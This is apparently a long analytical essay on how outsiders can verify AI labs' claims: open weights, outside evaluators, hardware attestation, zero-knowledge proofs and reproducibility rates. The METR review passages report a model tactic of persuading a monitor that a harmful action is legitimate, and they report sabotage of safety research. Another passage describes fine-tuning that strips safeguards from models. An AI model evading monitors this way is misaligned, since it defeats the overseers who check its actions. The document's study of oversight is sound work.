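The GPT-3 paper described the model's design, but the weights still gave OpenAI a long lead over anyone who wanted to release a similar model, because training took money and skill. A company in this position can't argue that releasing the weights would expose its design, which is already public. It can only argue that it doesn't want to give away an expensive product, which is a reasonable commercial position but a different argument.

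A paper that nobody can rebuild may also have value if its result can be checked in another way. A computer can check a proof without the model that found it, and a public service can show that some system handles 4 million tokens, even if outsiders don't know how. Knowing that such a system exists can encourage other researchers to look for a method.

The dilemma does hold for a paper whose contribution is the design. If Subquadratic described its attention method completely, competent rivals could build it from the description, and the weights would tell them little more. If it left out how the model chooses pairs, readers would have a promising claim but no method to test. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention a common compromise: release the weights and inference code, perhaps under a binding licence, and keep the training code private. This suits a company whose advantage lies in training,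 but it would not protect a new layer.

### The danger argument

Some labs withhold weights because they fear what people would do with them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* why a release is hard to control. When users found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. OpenAI could not have done this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, because people were downloading the model more than three million times a month and nobody can recall those copies.

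Safeguards don't reliably survive release either. A company's service can run a separate filter that blocks dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can leave the filter out. Developers also train models to refuse such requests, but further training can undo this, sometimes even when the new examples are harmless. People have published thousands of altered models without the original safeguards. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can remove any model's safeguards, so developers can only make removal take more work.

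Developers can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the training data. One team did this for biology using less than 1% of the training computation, although the filter also removed many harmless documents. The method seems to work best when a developer can leave out a whole field. It is harder to apply to hacking, because defending computers requires much of the same knowledge as attacking them. Another attempt at filtering, with gpt-oss, was ineffective.

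These facts apply to every open-weight model, including harmless ones, so a lab also has to show that its model could do serious damage and that bad actors couldn't get similar help elsewhere. If equally capable weights are already public, withholding another set prevents little. Even when a lab's model is ahead, withholding its weights helps only until others catch up.

GPT-2 is an early example of withholding weights. In February 2019 OpenAI published the paper and a small version of the model but withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. Two graduate students at Brown University released their own version in August. OpenAI released the original in November and said that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. Because the paper described the design, the delay gained nine months at most. The fears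 proved exaggerated for this model, which now costs $48 to match, but nobody could have known that in February, and the delay left time to study the smaller versions first.

In March 2023, OpenAI published GPT-4's test results but withheld its weights, architecture, size and training method. The GPT-4 technical report cited both competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. His answer fits the decision to withhold the model's size, because competitors can use the number of weights to estimate costs, but it is of little use to criminals.

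Anthropic went further in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company has never released the weights of any Claude model, but it also restricted access to this one to selected organisations, so most researchers could not even prompt it. The restriction was meant to let those organisations repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

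Many companies oppose laws that would impose such caution on open weights. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026) has more than 200 signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Anthropic. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They oppose a ban, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also leak, or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

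Helping defenders is a weak reason to release weights, because a lab can give defenders access without publishing the weights, as Anthropic did. The worry about undetected failures is a better reason, since outsiders can examine a downloaded model in ways that no company service allows. The letter doesn't commit its signers to publishing anything, and OpenAI and Google both signed it while keeping their best models closed.

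### What each argument would keep secret

The two arguments often lead to the same decision about a lab's best model, but they differ about nearly everything else the lab could release:

| Possible release | If the concern is danger | If the concern is competition |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a highly capable model | Withhold if it could do serious harm | Withhold |
| Architecture and inference code | Usually publish | Withhold if the design is new |
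| A small, harmless model with the same design | Publish | Withhold if the design is new |
| Training data and recipe | Withhold the dangerous parts | Withhold |
| Test results | Publish, without instructions for attacks | Publish |

Suppose a lab claims that its new attention layer is ten times as fast but says that the model containing it is too dangerous to release. The lab could put the layer in a model with 1 billion weights and publish that model with its code. Outsiders could then measure the speed and compare the layer with ordinary attention. Criminals would gain almost nothing, because much stronger models are already available. This test would be far better evidence than a bare figure, though it wouldn't confirm that the layer works equally well in the large model. If the lab refuses to release even the small model, danger probably isn't its main reason.

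Casper and colleagues also call for openness about methods and evaluations as well as weights. They suggest that labs release models in stages, giving partial access first and watching for unexpected uses. A lab that follows this advice can withhold a dangerous model and still explain how it works.

Some designs are exceptions because they are dangerous themselves. If a method made training ten times cheaper, groups with a tenth of the money could build the same dangerous model, and even a small demonstration would reveal the method. A lab concerned only about safety might therefore keep the design secret as well as the weights. But it would also have to keep the design out of its products' publicity, since Jev's rivals needed only a few weeks to build a similar product once they knew that it was possible and that people wanted it.

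## Checking a claim without a public release

A lab that keeps its weights private can still let selected outsiders test the model, or use cryptography to show which model produced an answer. These methods let fewer people check fewer things than releasing the weights would, and readers have to trust whoever did the checking or built the tools for it.

### Outside testers

Appen tested SubQ only by sending it questions. Some testers also read a lab's internal documents. METR, a non-profit that assesses advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, including material that the public versions leave out.

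In its August 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) was low as of 15 July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but mainly because they thought the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the methods were a poor test of the claim, because the results might have looked much the same if the claim had been false.

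One of METR's objections concerned a benchmark Anthropic used to estimate whether a model could evade the company's internal monitoring. According to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, METR found that the benchmark missed some tactics, such as persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since used such tactics in real incidents.

The unpublished version of the report contained past examples of worrying behaviour and the monitors' responses. After reading them, the reviewers thought that the monitoring was weaker, and models more likely to sabotage safety research, than the public evidence suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the items it had withheld. Someone who had read only the public version would have been too optimistic, and still can't examine the examples that changed the reviewers' minds.

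Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. The review was critical, which is some evidence that the veto didn't soften it, although readers might never have heard of a review that Anthropic had blocked. The review was also fairly light, since it was based only on the internal report.

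Reading a lab's documents can uncover plain mistakes. In an earlier review, from May, METR (2026) looked at Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had supported this with a staff survey, in which METR found one missing answer counted as a "no". METR judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and accepted the conclusion only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

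External review takes time for both the reviewer and the developer. 春夏冬 describes a trial review by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, which received 110 pages of extra material and sent Anthropic more than 70 follow-up questions over two months.

### What testers may see and publish

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The six team members have company laptops, desks and internal tools, according to 春夏冬. They can publish their analysis without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in them, but METR can tell readers how much access it had.

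Anthropic normally doesn't share its models' architecture with the evaluation team. It reasons that evaluators also work with other companies, that a leaked design would be damaging, and that the design seldom matters for judging risk. This policy is sensible for a safety review, and Anthropic can make exceptions. But evaluators who haven't seen the architecture usually couldn't check a claim about a new attention layer.

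METR's next assessment, published in November, shows how much evidence a lab may remove from a published review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers. Readers get the estimate and a table of which important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but they can't repeat the reasoning.

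Redactions sometimes matter less. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to the report's conclusions except what the text notes.

Private access can also correct a misleading public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just below 2 and added that Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly 2" would have told readers more.

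Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the evidence should be public. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so evaluators have no standard procedure, and their verdicts depend on judgements that outsiders can't inspect. This is a strong objection to relying on private reviews of risk. It matters much less for a claim like the invented lab's score of 85, since a tester can run a published harness and report the number. Anthropic answers that some of the evidence would help malicious people or competitors. That may justify keeping it private, but readers still can't check the verdict.

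Other labs have been vaguer about their terms. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised evaluators desks, badges, laptops and the right to publish. Ten days later OpenAI offered to let outside groups assess models during training instead of only before launch. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, points out that OpenAI named no partner, date or terms of access in this offer, and mentioned office access only as a possibility for the most sensitive work. OpenAI was in talks with METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

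The terms matter because testing during training could mean anything from sending a few prompts to one checkpoint to having full access to the logs. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what evaluators publish, out of concern for trade secrets.

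### FrontierMath and the independence of testers

A tester's independence depends partly on who pays for the test and who can see the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, far more than any earlier model. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems then learned that OpenAI had funded the project.

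According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and could see the problems and solutions except for those in a holdout set. Epoch remained free to test any model and publish the results. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch added that its contract had limited what it could disclose, and that OpenAI's agreement not to train on the problems was only verbal.

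Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke this agreement, but outsiders have no way to check. A company can also misuse test problems without training on them, by adjusting its methods until those methods do well on the test.

The holdout set helps because a model that had learned the solutions to the other problems should do worse on it. Epoch planned to put 50 problems in this set. If a model solves about 25% of the problems, the standard error of its score is 6.1 points on those 50 and 2.7 points on the other 250. Chance could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points between the two scores, so the comparison would catch blatant memorisation but not a modest advantage.

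Epoch itself later tested the released version of o3 and got about 10%. The model and the set of problems had both changed since December, so the first score wasn't necessarily false. But the difference shows why readers needed a score from someone other than OpenAI, even though OpenAI had paid for the test.

Anthropic accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially, but it directly funds evaluation work by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says the money should come from a pooled fund or government, but that neither is available yet. Reports differ on the amount. Constantin describes at least $1 billion over five years as a payment from Anthropic, while 春夏冬 says each company expects to invest at least that much in the field. Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic's, so it would have reasons to stay on good terms with Anthropic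 even if someone else paid for the evaluations.

METR took no payment for its November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. It still depends on Anthropic for access, which the company could decline to renew after a harsh report. A law that guaranteed access might remove this dependence, but a pooled fund wouldn't.

### Experiments on a model that someone else runs

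Testers who want to know how a model works need its internal signals as well as its answers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service led from Northeastern University, provides both for large open-weight models that few universities have the hardware to run.

Suppose a researcher wants to know which layer of a model recalls that Paris is the capital of France. They write a short program that runs a prompt about France, saves the signals at layer 20, and inserts them at the same place while the model processes a prompt about Italy. The researcher's computer sends the program to NDIF, whose servers already have the model loaded. The servers run it and return only the numbers requested. If the model now answers "Paris" to the prompt about Italy, layer 20 carries information about the answer. The researcher can repeat this for other layers.

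Researchers have to trust NDIF to run the right model and carry out their instructions correctly. But because the weights are public, anyone with enough hardware can repeat the experiment elsewhere. The service costs researchers little because many of them share one loaded copy of the model.

No leading lab is known to offer anything similar to the public for its closed models. One reason is that internal signals reveal much more about a model than its text does. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, a single list of signals would reveal the width, 4,096. A user who could read the numbers going into and coming out of one query array could solve for all 16.8 million of its weights with 4,096 independent input-output pairs. A lab could return only averages or yes-or-no answers, but this would rule out many experiments.

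A lab can instead give a few researchers access under contract. Goodfire, a company that specialises in studying models' internal workings, is one of the four assessors that signed with OpenAI in November. Depending on what OpenAI lets it see, this may be the nearest equivalent to a public release for a closed model, though other researchers still couldn't repeat its experiments.

### Committing to a model with a hash

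A published hash is the simplest of the assurances about versions that Michaelov and colleagues want, and it would also have helped with the doubts about Reflection 70B. The lab publishes the hash of its weight file with the date, and a tester who later receives the file calculates the hash again. If the hashes match, the file is the one the lab had on that date, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

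A lab can publish a hash of its weights without revealing them, and computing the hash takes minutes even for a very large file. A tester who later receives the weights can check that they match the hash, and needs to trust only the hash function and the record of the date. But the hash doesn't show that the model achieved the claimed score or that the lab's service runs that model. A lab could also publish hashes for twenty models and later reveal only the best, so it should state in advance which hash belongs to which claim.

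### Secure hardware

Some processors can certify which program they ran, a process called attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key inside each chip. When a program starts, the chip calculates a hash of it. The tester sends a new random number, and the chip signs this number together with the hash. The tester checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key. The random number prevents the lab from reusing an old signature.

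To certify a benchmark score, the program would also hash the weights it loads, run the model on the questions and include the answers in what it signs. The tester could then compare the hash of the weights with the one the lab published.

A hash of the program is useless to a tester who doesn't know what the program does, so somebody has to read the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the hash matches. If the lab wants to keep its code secret, an auditor could do this under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor.

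Nvidia's H100 chips support attestation, and the protections usually slow a large language model by only a few percent. The main weakness is that a lab often owns the machine it uses to prove its honesty. In October 2025 academics published an attack called TEE.fail, in which they extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a lab has in its own data centre, so a tester would do better to use a machine that an independent company keeps.

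In principle, secure hardware could also certify a training run by recording hashes of the data, the training code and the finished weights. This would be far harder for a large model, which may train on thousands of chips for months.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing its weights, and without relying on a secure chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve on 2 November. It works in four steps:

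1. The provider publishes a commitment, which is a fingerprint of one exact set of weights. Like a hash, it no longer matches if any weight changes.
2. The model answers a user's prompt in the ordinary way.
3. The provider's computer goes through the calculation again and produces a proof that the committed weights lead from the prompt to the answer.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer.

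The user's computer doesn't have to repeat the calculation, because the proof lets it catch errors with random checks. Suppose the correct calculation corresponds to one straight line and a false calculation to another. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the computer compares them at a point chosen at random from a million, the chance that they match there is at most one in a million. Real systems use more complicated curves and far more points, but they rely on the same principle.

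If the provider knew the point in advance, it could prepare a false line that passes through it. The system therefore makes the provider fix its numbers first and then derives the point from their hash. It also masks the real numbers with random ones so that the proof doesn't reveal the weights.

The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion per token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main costs:

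| Step | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Making proofs | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Extra GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for 1,024 tokens |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

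The only earlier proof for this model took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*). FlashProve takes about nine seconds, which is more than 5,000 times as fast, though some of the difference may come from the hardware. It reaches this speed by proving 24 requests together. A single request runs at only 17 tokens per second (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*).

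At these speeds, proving a whole benchmark can be cheap. For 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each, making the proofs would take about 80 minutes on one GPU and cost less than $3 at $2 an hour. A tester would need to download 9.4 gigabytes and could check everything in under two and a half hours. The obstacle is that FlashProve accepts at most 1,024 tokens per request, whereas models often write many thousands while solving a hard mathematics problem.

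Proving every answer from a busy service would take far too much GPU time, but users could ask for proofs of a random sample afterwards. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7% to 9% to the provider's GPU time. If the provider had secretly sent 5% of its answers from a cheaper model, 100 random proof requests would have a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those answers, for which the provider couldn't produce a valid proof.

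Users have to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proofs. Anthropic's team used Lean to prove the important properties of its method and to write a slow reference verifier. Pogorelec reports that the team warns the paper, the Lean version and the working code may not match exactly. The program that makes the proofs has no formal verification, but this matters less because a correct verifier would reject bad proofs.

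Like computation on encrypted weights, the method doesn't hide the architecture, because a checker normally needs to know which calculations a proof covers. So Subquadratic would have had to reveal how its attention layer works.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose the invented lab trains a model on all the questions and answers from test B. It then publishes a commitment to the finished model, runs the test, scores 85 and releases a valid proof for every answer. The proofs would be just as valid if the lab had never seen the test, so a reader can't use them to tell whether the model was trained on it.

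The proofs also cover only the answers the lab chose to prove. If the lab ran every question ten times and kept a correct answer whenever there was one, the selected answers would all pass verification. To prevent this, the lab and the tester could agree on the sampling settings and random numbers before the run, so that the model can give only one answer to each question.

Training on the test is harder to rule out. But if the lab publishes its commitment on 1 March and an independent tester writes new questions in April, the committed model can't have been trained on them. The tester can then ask for proofs of the answers and publish the questions afterwards. This method works only for the new test. To rule out training on an older test whose score it had already announced, a lab would have to open its training data to someone or certify the whole training run.

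### The five claims again

None of the substitutes lets a tester settle all five of the invented lab's claims at reasonable cost. To compare two closed models, a tester needs both companies to cooperate. Proofs of inference contain no reliable record of how long the original calculation took, so they can't confirm a running cost. To check the training cost, somebody has to see the logs and bills.

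A tester inside the lab could examine the two training runs needed to test the attention layer, if the lab had done them and was willing to reveal the design.

| Claim | Tester with private access | Remote experiments on the model | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model once scored 85 | Yes, from records the tester trusts | Only by running the test again | Yes, if it certified the original run | Yes, for short answers |
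| It would score 85 again | Yes, while access lasts | Yes, while the service keeps that version | Yes, with new certified runs | Yes, with new proofs |
| It beats a rival | Yes, with access to both models | Yes, if a service hosts both | Yes, if both labs take part | Yes, if both labs take part |
| It costs a tenth as much | Yes, with measurements, logs and bills | No | Running cost only, if the tester times it | No |
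| The new layer is the cause | Only with matched training runs and access to the design | Clues, but no proof | In principle, by certifying both training runs | Not with proofs of inference |

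## What journals and conferences require, and how often papers can be re-run

Journals and conferences can refuse to publish a result unless the lab releases code or weights it would otherwise keep private. They also make exceptions, and the best-known one is for AlphaFold 3.

### AlphaFold 3

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 model predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins together with the molecules they bind to, such as DNA, RNA and drugs. Biologists could download its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, and had built many tools on it. When *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024, biologists got only pseudocode (an outline of the program's steps) and a website that allowed ten predictions a day.

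Ten scientists, including Wankowicz and Beltrao, protested in a letter to the editors, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had repeatedly asked for the code but never received it. The signatories pointed out that the website did not accept new organic molecules of the kind chemists design as drugs, so outsiders could not test the paper's predictions for such molecules, which were among its central claims. Turning the pseudocode into a working program would take months, and restricted access to the original would make the result hard to validate. The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that a paper that disclosed so little belonged on a company website.

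*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publishing AlphaFold3 without its code in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024). She said the journal accepts that some code can't be public, and that its editors consider biosecurity and ethical problems when they decide. When code can't be released, they ask for a substitute, which in this case was pseudocode. According to a *Nature* news report quoted in Human Progress' *AI Protein Prediction Tool AlphaFold3 Is Now More Open*, DeepMind thought a web server struck the right balance between helping researchers and protecting its business. Isomorphic Labs, a DeepMind spin-off, was using the model to look for drugs.

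A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch story made a better case for the exception, saying they would rather companies published big advances with restrictions than kept them secret. A strict rule might have left biologists with neither the paper nor the website. But *Nature* probably had more bargaining power than it used. After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind promised on X to release the model, including the weights, for academic use within six months. An essay in Undark objected that the post was not a binding agreement with the journal.

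DeepMind kept the promise on 11 November 2024. Anyone can download the code for non-commercial use, but only scientists with an academic affiliation can get the weights, and they have to apply. Goddard (2024), in *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*, put the wait at two to three days. A university group can therefore re-run the paper's predictions, but a drug company that wants to check them before relying on the method can't.

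Other groups rebuilt the model. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* presents RosettaFold-3, which came closer to AlphaFold 3's performance than earlier open versions but did not match it. OpenFold3, covered in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, appeared as a preview in October 2025, 17 months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. In March 2026 the OpenFold Consortium added the training data to the weights, code and evaluation scripts. By the consortium's own measurements, OpenFold3 is competitive with AlphaFold 3 on most kinds of molecule, although antibodies bound to their targets remain difficult.

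The rebuilds are good evidence that the published method works, since independent teams used it to come close to the original results. They don't show that the pseudocode was enough on its own, because the teams could also consult the code DeepMind released in November 2024. OpenFold3 also lets outsiders change the training data and see how the predictions change, which DeepMind's release does not.

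*Nature*'s publisher now states in *Our Code Policy* that anyone who submits a paper agrees to make relevant new code freely available to researchers. The *Nature* journals also require authors to submit code for peer review, so Dunbrack should have received the code under that rule. But Wankowicz and colleagues complained in 2024 that the journal had not enforced its written policies, so editors' willingness to turn down a famous lab matters more than the wording. The policy allows exceptions to public release, for example where sharing code would expose private data, but authors must then state the conditions for access.

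### What the rules require

The large AI conferences ask for less than *Nature* does. Hicsonmez and colleagues summarise the rules at several of them:

| Venue | Does the author have to release code? | What reviewers do |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | No, but a checklist on reproducibility is mandatory | May read the code |
| ICLR | No, but encouraged | May read the code |
| ICML | No, but availability counts in the decision | Choose whether to look at it |
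| ACL Rolling Review | No, but a checklist is mandatory | Rate how easily others could reproduce the results |
| *Nature* | Yes for peer review, with exceptions for public release | Receive the code |
| *PLOS Biology* | Yes, with legal and ethical exemptions | May read the code |

NeurIPS introduced its checklist in 2019. Authors state whether they have released code and data, described their settings and reported error bars, and they can answer "no" if they give a reason. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main natural language processing conferences, asks similar questions about model sizes, computing budgets and settings. Authors must say what is missing, but neither checklist requires them to supply it.

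None of these venues has a separate rule for companies, though companies benefit most from the exceptions. The 2025 NeurIPS guidance accepts limited access to a closed model if other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a double standard in practice, in which readers expect academics to release everything but accept less from companies.

Some venues are stricter. VLDB, a database conference, requires authors to submit code. *PLOS Biology* has required authors to share code since 1 January 2026, according to its *Code Availability*, and its staff review each request for an exemption. ASIACCS, a computer security conference, asks for code but did not evaluate any in 2026. ICPR, a pattern recognition conference, makes sharing code optional and gives a badge to accepted papers whose code passes a separate review.

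Hicsonmez and colleagues argue that AI conferences should care about missing code even when a paper is honest, because the paper's score can keep other people's work from being published. Reviewers expect a new method to beat the best published score, but without the code nobody can tell whether that score depended on an unreported trick. Hicsonmez and colleagues know researchers who have responded by refusing to compare their methods with any paper that lacks code.

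The computer scientist Chris Drummond has argued against stricter rules, saying that reproducibility isn't essential to science, that misconduct does little damage, and that requiring code would make acceptance depend on narrow technical criteria. A paper can contain a good idea and a bad experiment. But most papers at these conferences support the idea with a number, and a reader who can't check the number has less reason to try the idea.

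### How many papers come with code and weights

Hicsonmez and colleagues counted code and weight releases for 55,377 papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at five conferences, two on computer vision (CVPR and ICCV) and three on machine learning in general. A program collected the links in each paper, and a small language model picked the one most likely to lead to the code. The program then tried to download the files, and the language model judged whether they included training code, test code and weights. The researchers adjusted the language model's instructions until the results matched a human reading of 100 papers.

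They report a marked fall in code sharing at all five conferences in 2025. The counts in their appendix give a more mixed picture. These are the shares of accepted papers at the last edition before 2025 (2023 for ICCV, otherwise 2024) and in 2025:

| Conference | Training or test code | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | 46% → 44% | 43% → 39% | 29% → 26% |
| ICCV | 48% → 41% | 46% → 35% | 30% → 25% |
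| ICLR | 52% → 51% | 49% → 45% | 22% → 22% |
| ICML | 44% → 44% | 40% → 39% | 16% → 16% |
| NeurIPS | 51% → 49% | 47% → 36% | 21% → 17% |

Training code became less common everywhere, but the share of papers with any code barely changed at ICLR and rose slightly at ICML. Over the whole period, the share with any code rose from 39% in 2021 to 47% in 2025. Weights are much scarcer than code. Some papers are theoretical and have no weights to release, but the researchers found that the share of theoretical papers was shrinking, so it can't explain a decline.

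The drop at NeurIPS may be partly a measurement error. For 2025, the language model found a supposed code link in 5,066 of 5,290 papers, but the program failed to download from 2,067 of those links, more than twice as many as the year before. Many of the failed links probably didn't lead to code, and the program may have missed a real repository elsewhere in the same paper.

A smaller audit of the same conference, *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing* by Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, found retrievable code for 87 of 100 randomly chosen papers with experiments. Even if a fifth of all NeurIPS papers had no experiments and no code, that rate would imply that about 70% of all papers had code, well above the 49% from Hicsonmez and colleagues. They thought their method slightly overestimated releases, but it seems to have missed many at NeurIPS.

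Having some code is a low standard, though. Iversen and colleagues used an AI agent to trace each paper's results to the code that produced them. The agent found the code for every traced result in only 8% of the papers. The most common problems were missing parts and code that didn't match the paper's description. So a reader can usually run something from a paper's repository, but often can't run the experiment they want to check.

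Papers with code had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation. Well-known groups may be more likely both to share code and to be cited, and authors may take more trouble to release a method that they expect to be popular.

Release rates also vary by field. In *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, Corley, Lehmann and colleagues (2026) examined 152 papers on models that interpret satellite images and similar data. Developers present these models as general tools that others can adapt to map crops or floods, yet 39% of the papers released no weights. About half of the papers without weights had public code, but a user would still have to pay to train the model again.

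Corley and colleagues also compared scores across papers. In 252 cases, at least two papers gave a score for the same model on the same test, using the same general method. Half of these agreed to within 0.1 points, but 47 differed by at least 5 points and 18 by at least 10. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another on a test of mapping cashew plantations. The papers don't give enough detail to show whether they set up the test in the same way. Even scores that agree closely may not be independent, because authors may copy a rival's score from an earlier paper instead of running the model. Corley and colleagues want authors to mark every score as copied or re-run, which would take almost no effort.

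### How often a repeat succeeds

Counting releases doesn't show whether anyone can repeat the results. Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using their code and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The best predictor of success was how readable the paper was, meaning how clear its details and how useful its pseudocode were. His success rate also depended on his skill and patience, so another researcher might have got a different figure from the same papers.

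In December 2024, Odd Erik Gundersen and colleagues reported an attempt to repeat 30 highly cited AI studies, using the original materials where they existed. They gave up on eight that needed data or hardware they couldn't obtain, and repeated half of the other 22 at least partly. They succeeded with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), but with five of the fifteen that shared only data (33%). One more failure in the first group would have lowered its rate to 71%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

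The comparison can't show that sharing code caused the difference, since careful researchers may both share code and do work that holds up. The more useful finding for editors is that badly documented code helped about as much as well-documented code. Authors often say they had no time to tidy their code, but on this evidence they should publish it anyway.

Volunteers have long done such repeats. In the 2019 NeurIPS challenge, they took on 173 of 1,427 accepted papers. Its successor, the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, is now an official NeurIPS track and, according to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, welcomes repeats whether or not they confirm the original. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's own *MLRC 2026* lists 16 accepted papers, to be presented on 10 December. The track gives researchers some credit for the work, but even if each paper re-examined ten others, it would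 cover a small fraction of one year's conference.

### 2,226 papers in 19 days

AI agents can cover many more papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face and alphaXiv, a site for discussing research papers, ran a contest to reproduce the results of papers accepted at ICML 2026. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers and published 6,816 logbooks of the agents' work.

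Hugging Face's instructions, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, required the agents to identify a paper's main claims, test each one, and publish the scripts, logs and costs. If the authors had released no code, the agent had to write its own. It could also replace a commercial model with a similar open one when the model wasn't the paper's contribution, and Hugging Face (2026) still counted this as a full reproduction. Many of the successes would therefore be replications in ACM's terms.

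Another language model then judged each logbook. It gave two points for fully confirming a claim, two for fully refuting it, one for a test at "toy" scale and none for an inconclusive result. These were the results for the 2,226 papers:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| Every claim reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one claim verified | 51% |
| At least one claim refuted or contested | 23% |
| Independent teams reached conflicting results | 242 (11%) |

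The rows overlap, but at least 26% of the papers must have had no claim verified or refuted. Abid attributes many of the inconclusive cases to missing code, data or weights, and to tests too small to settle the claim. The small tests reflect the limits of the contest as much as those of the papers, because Hugging Face gave $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 participants who asked for it, which is not enough to train most models at full size.

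The 23% is not an error rate for ICML, because participants chose the papers and the scoring rewarded a refutation as much as a confirmation, so an agent had more to gain from a firm verdict than from admitting doubt. People later showed that some of the refutations were wrong, but others held up. The agents found a flawed theorem about robustness, a paper whose code optimised a different quantity from the one in its theory, and a test score distorted by the filler tokens that pad texts to equal length. Several authors confirmed the findings and began making corrections.

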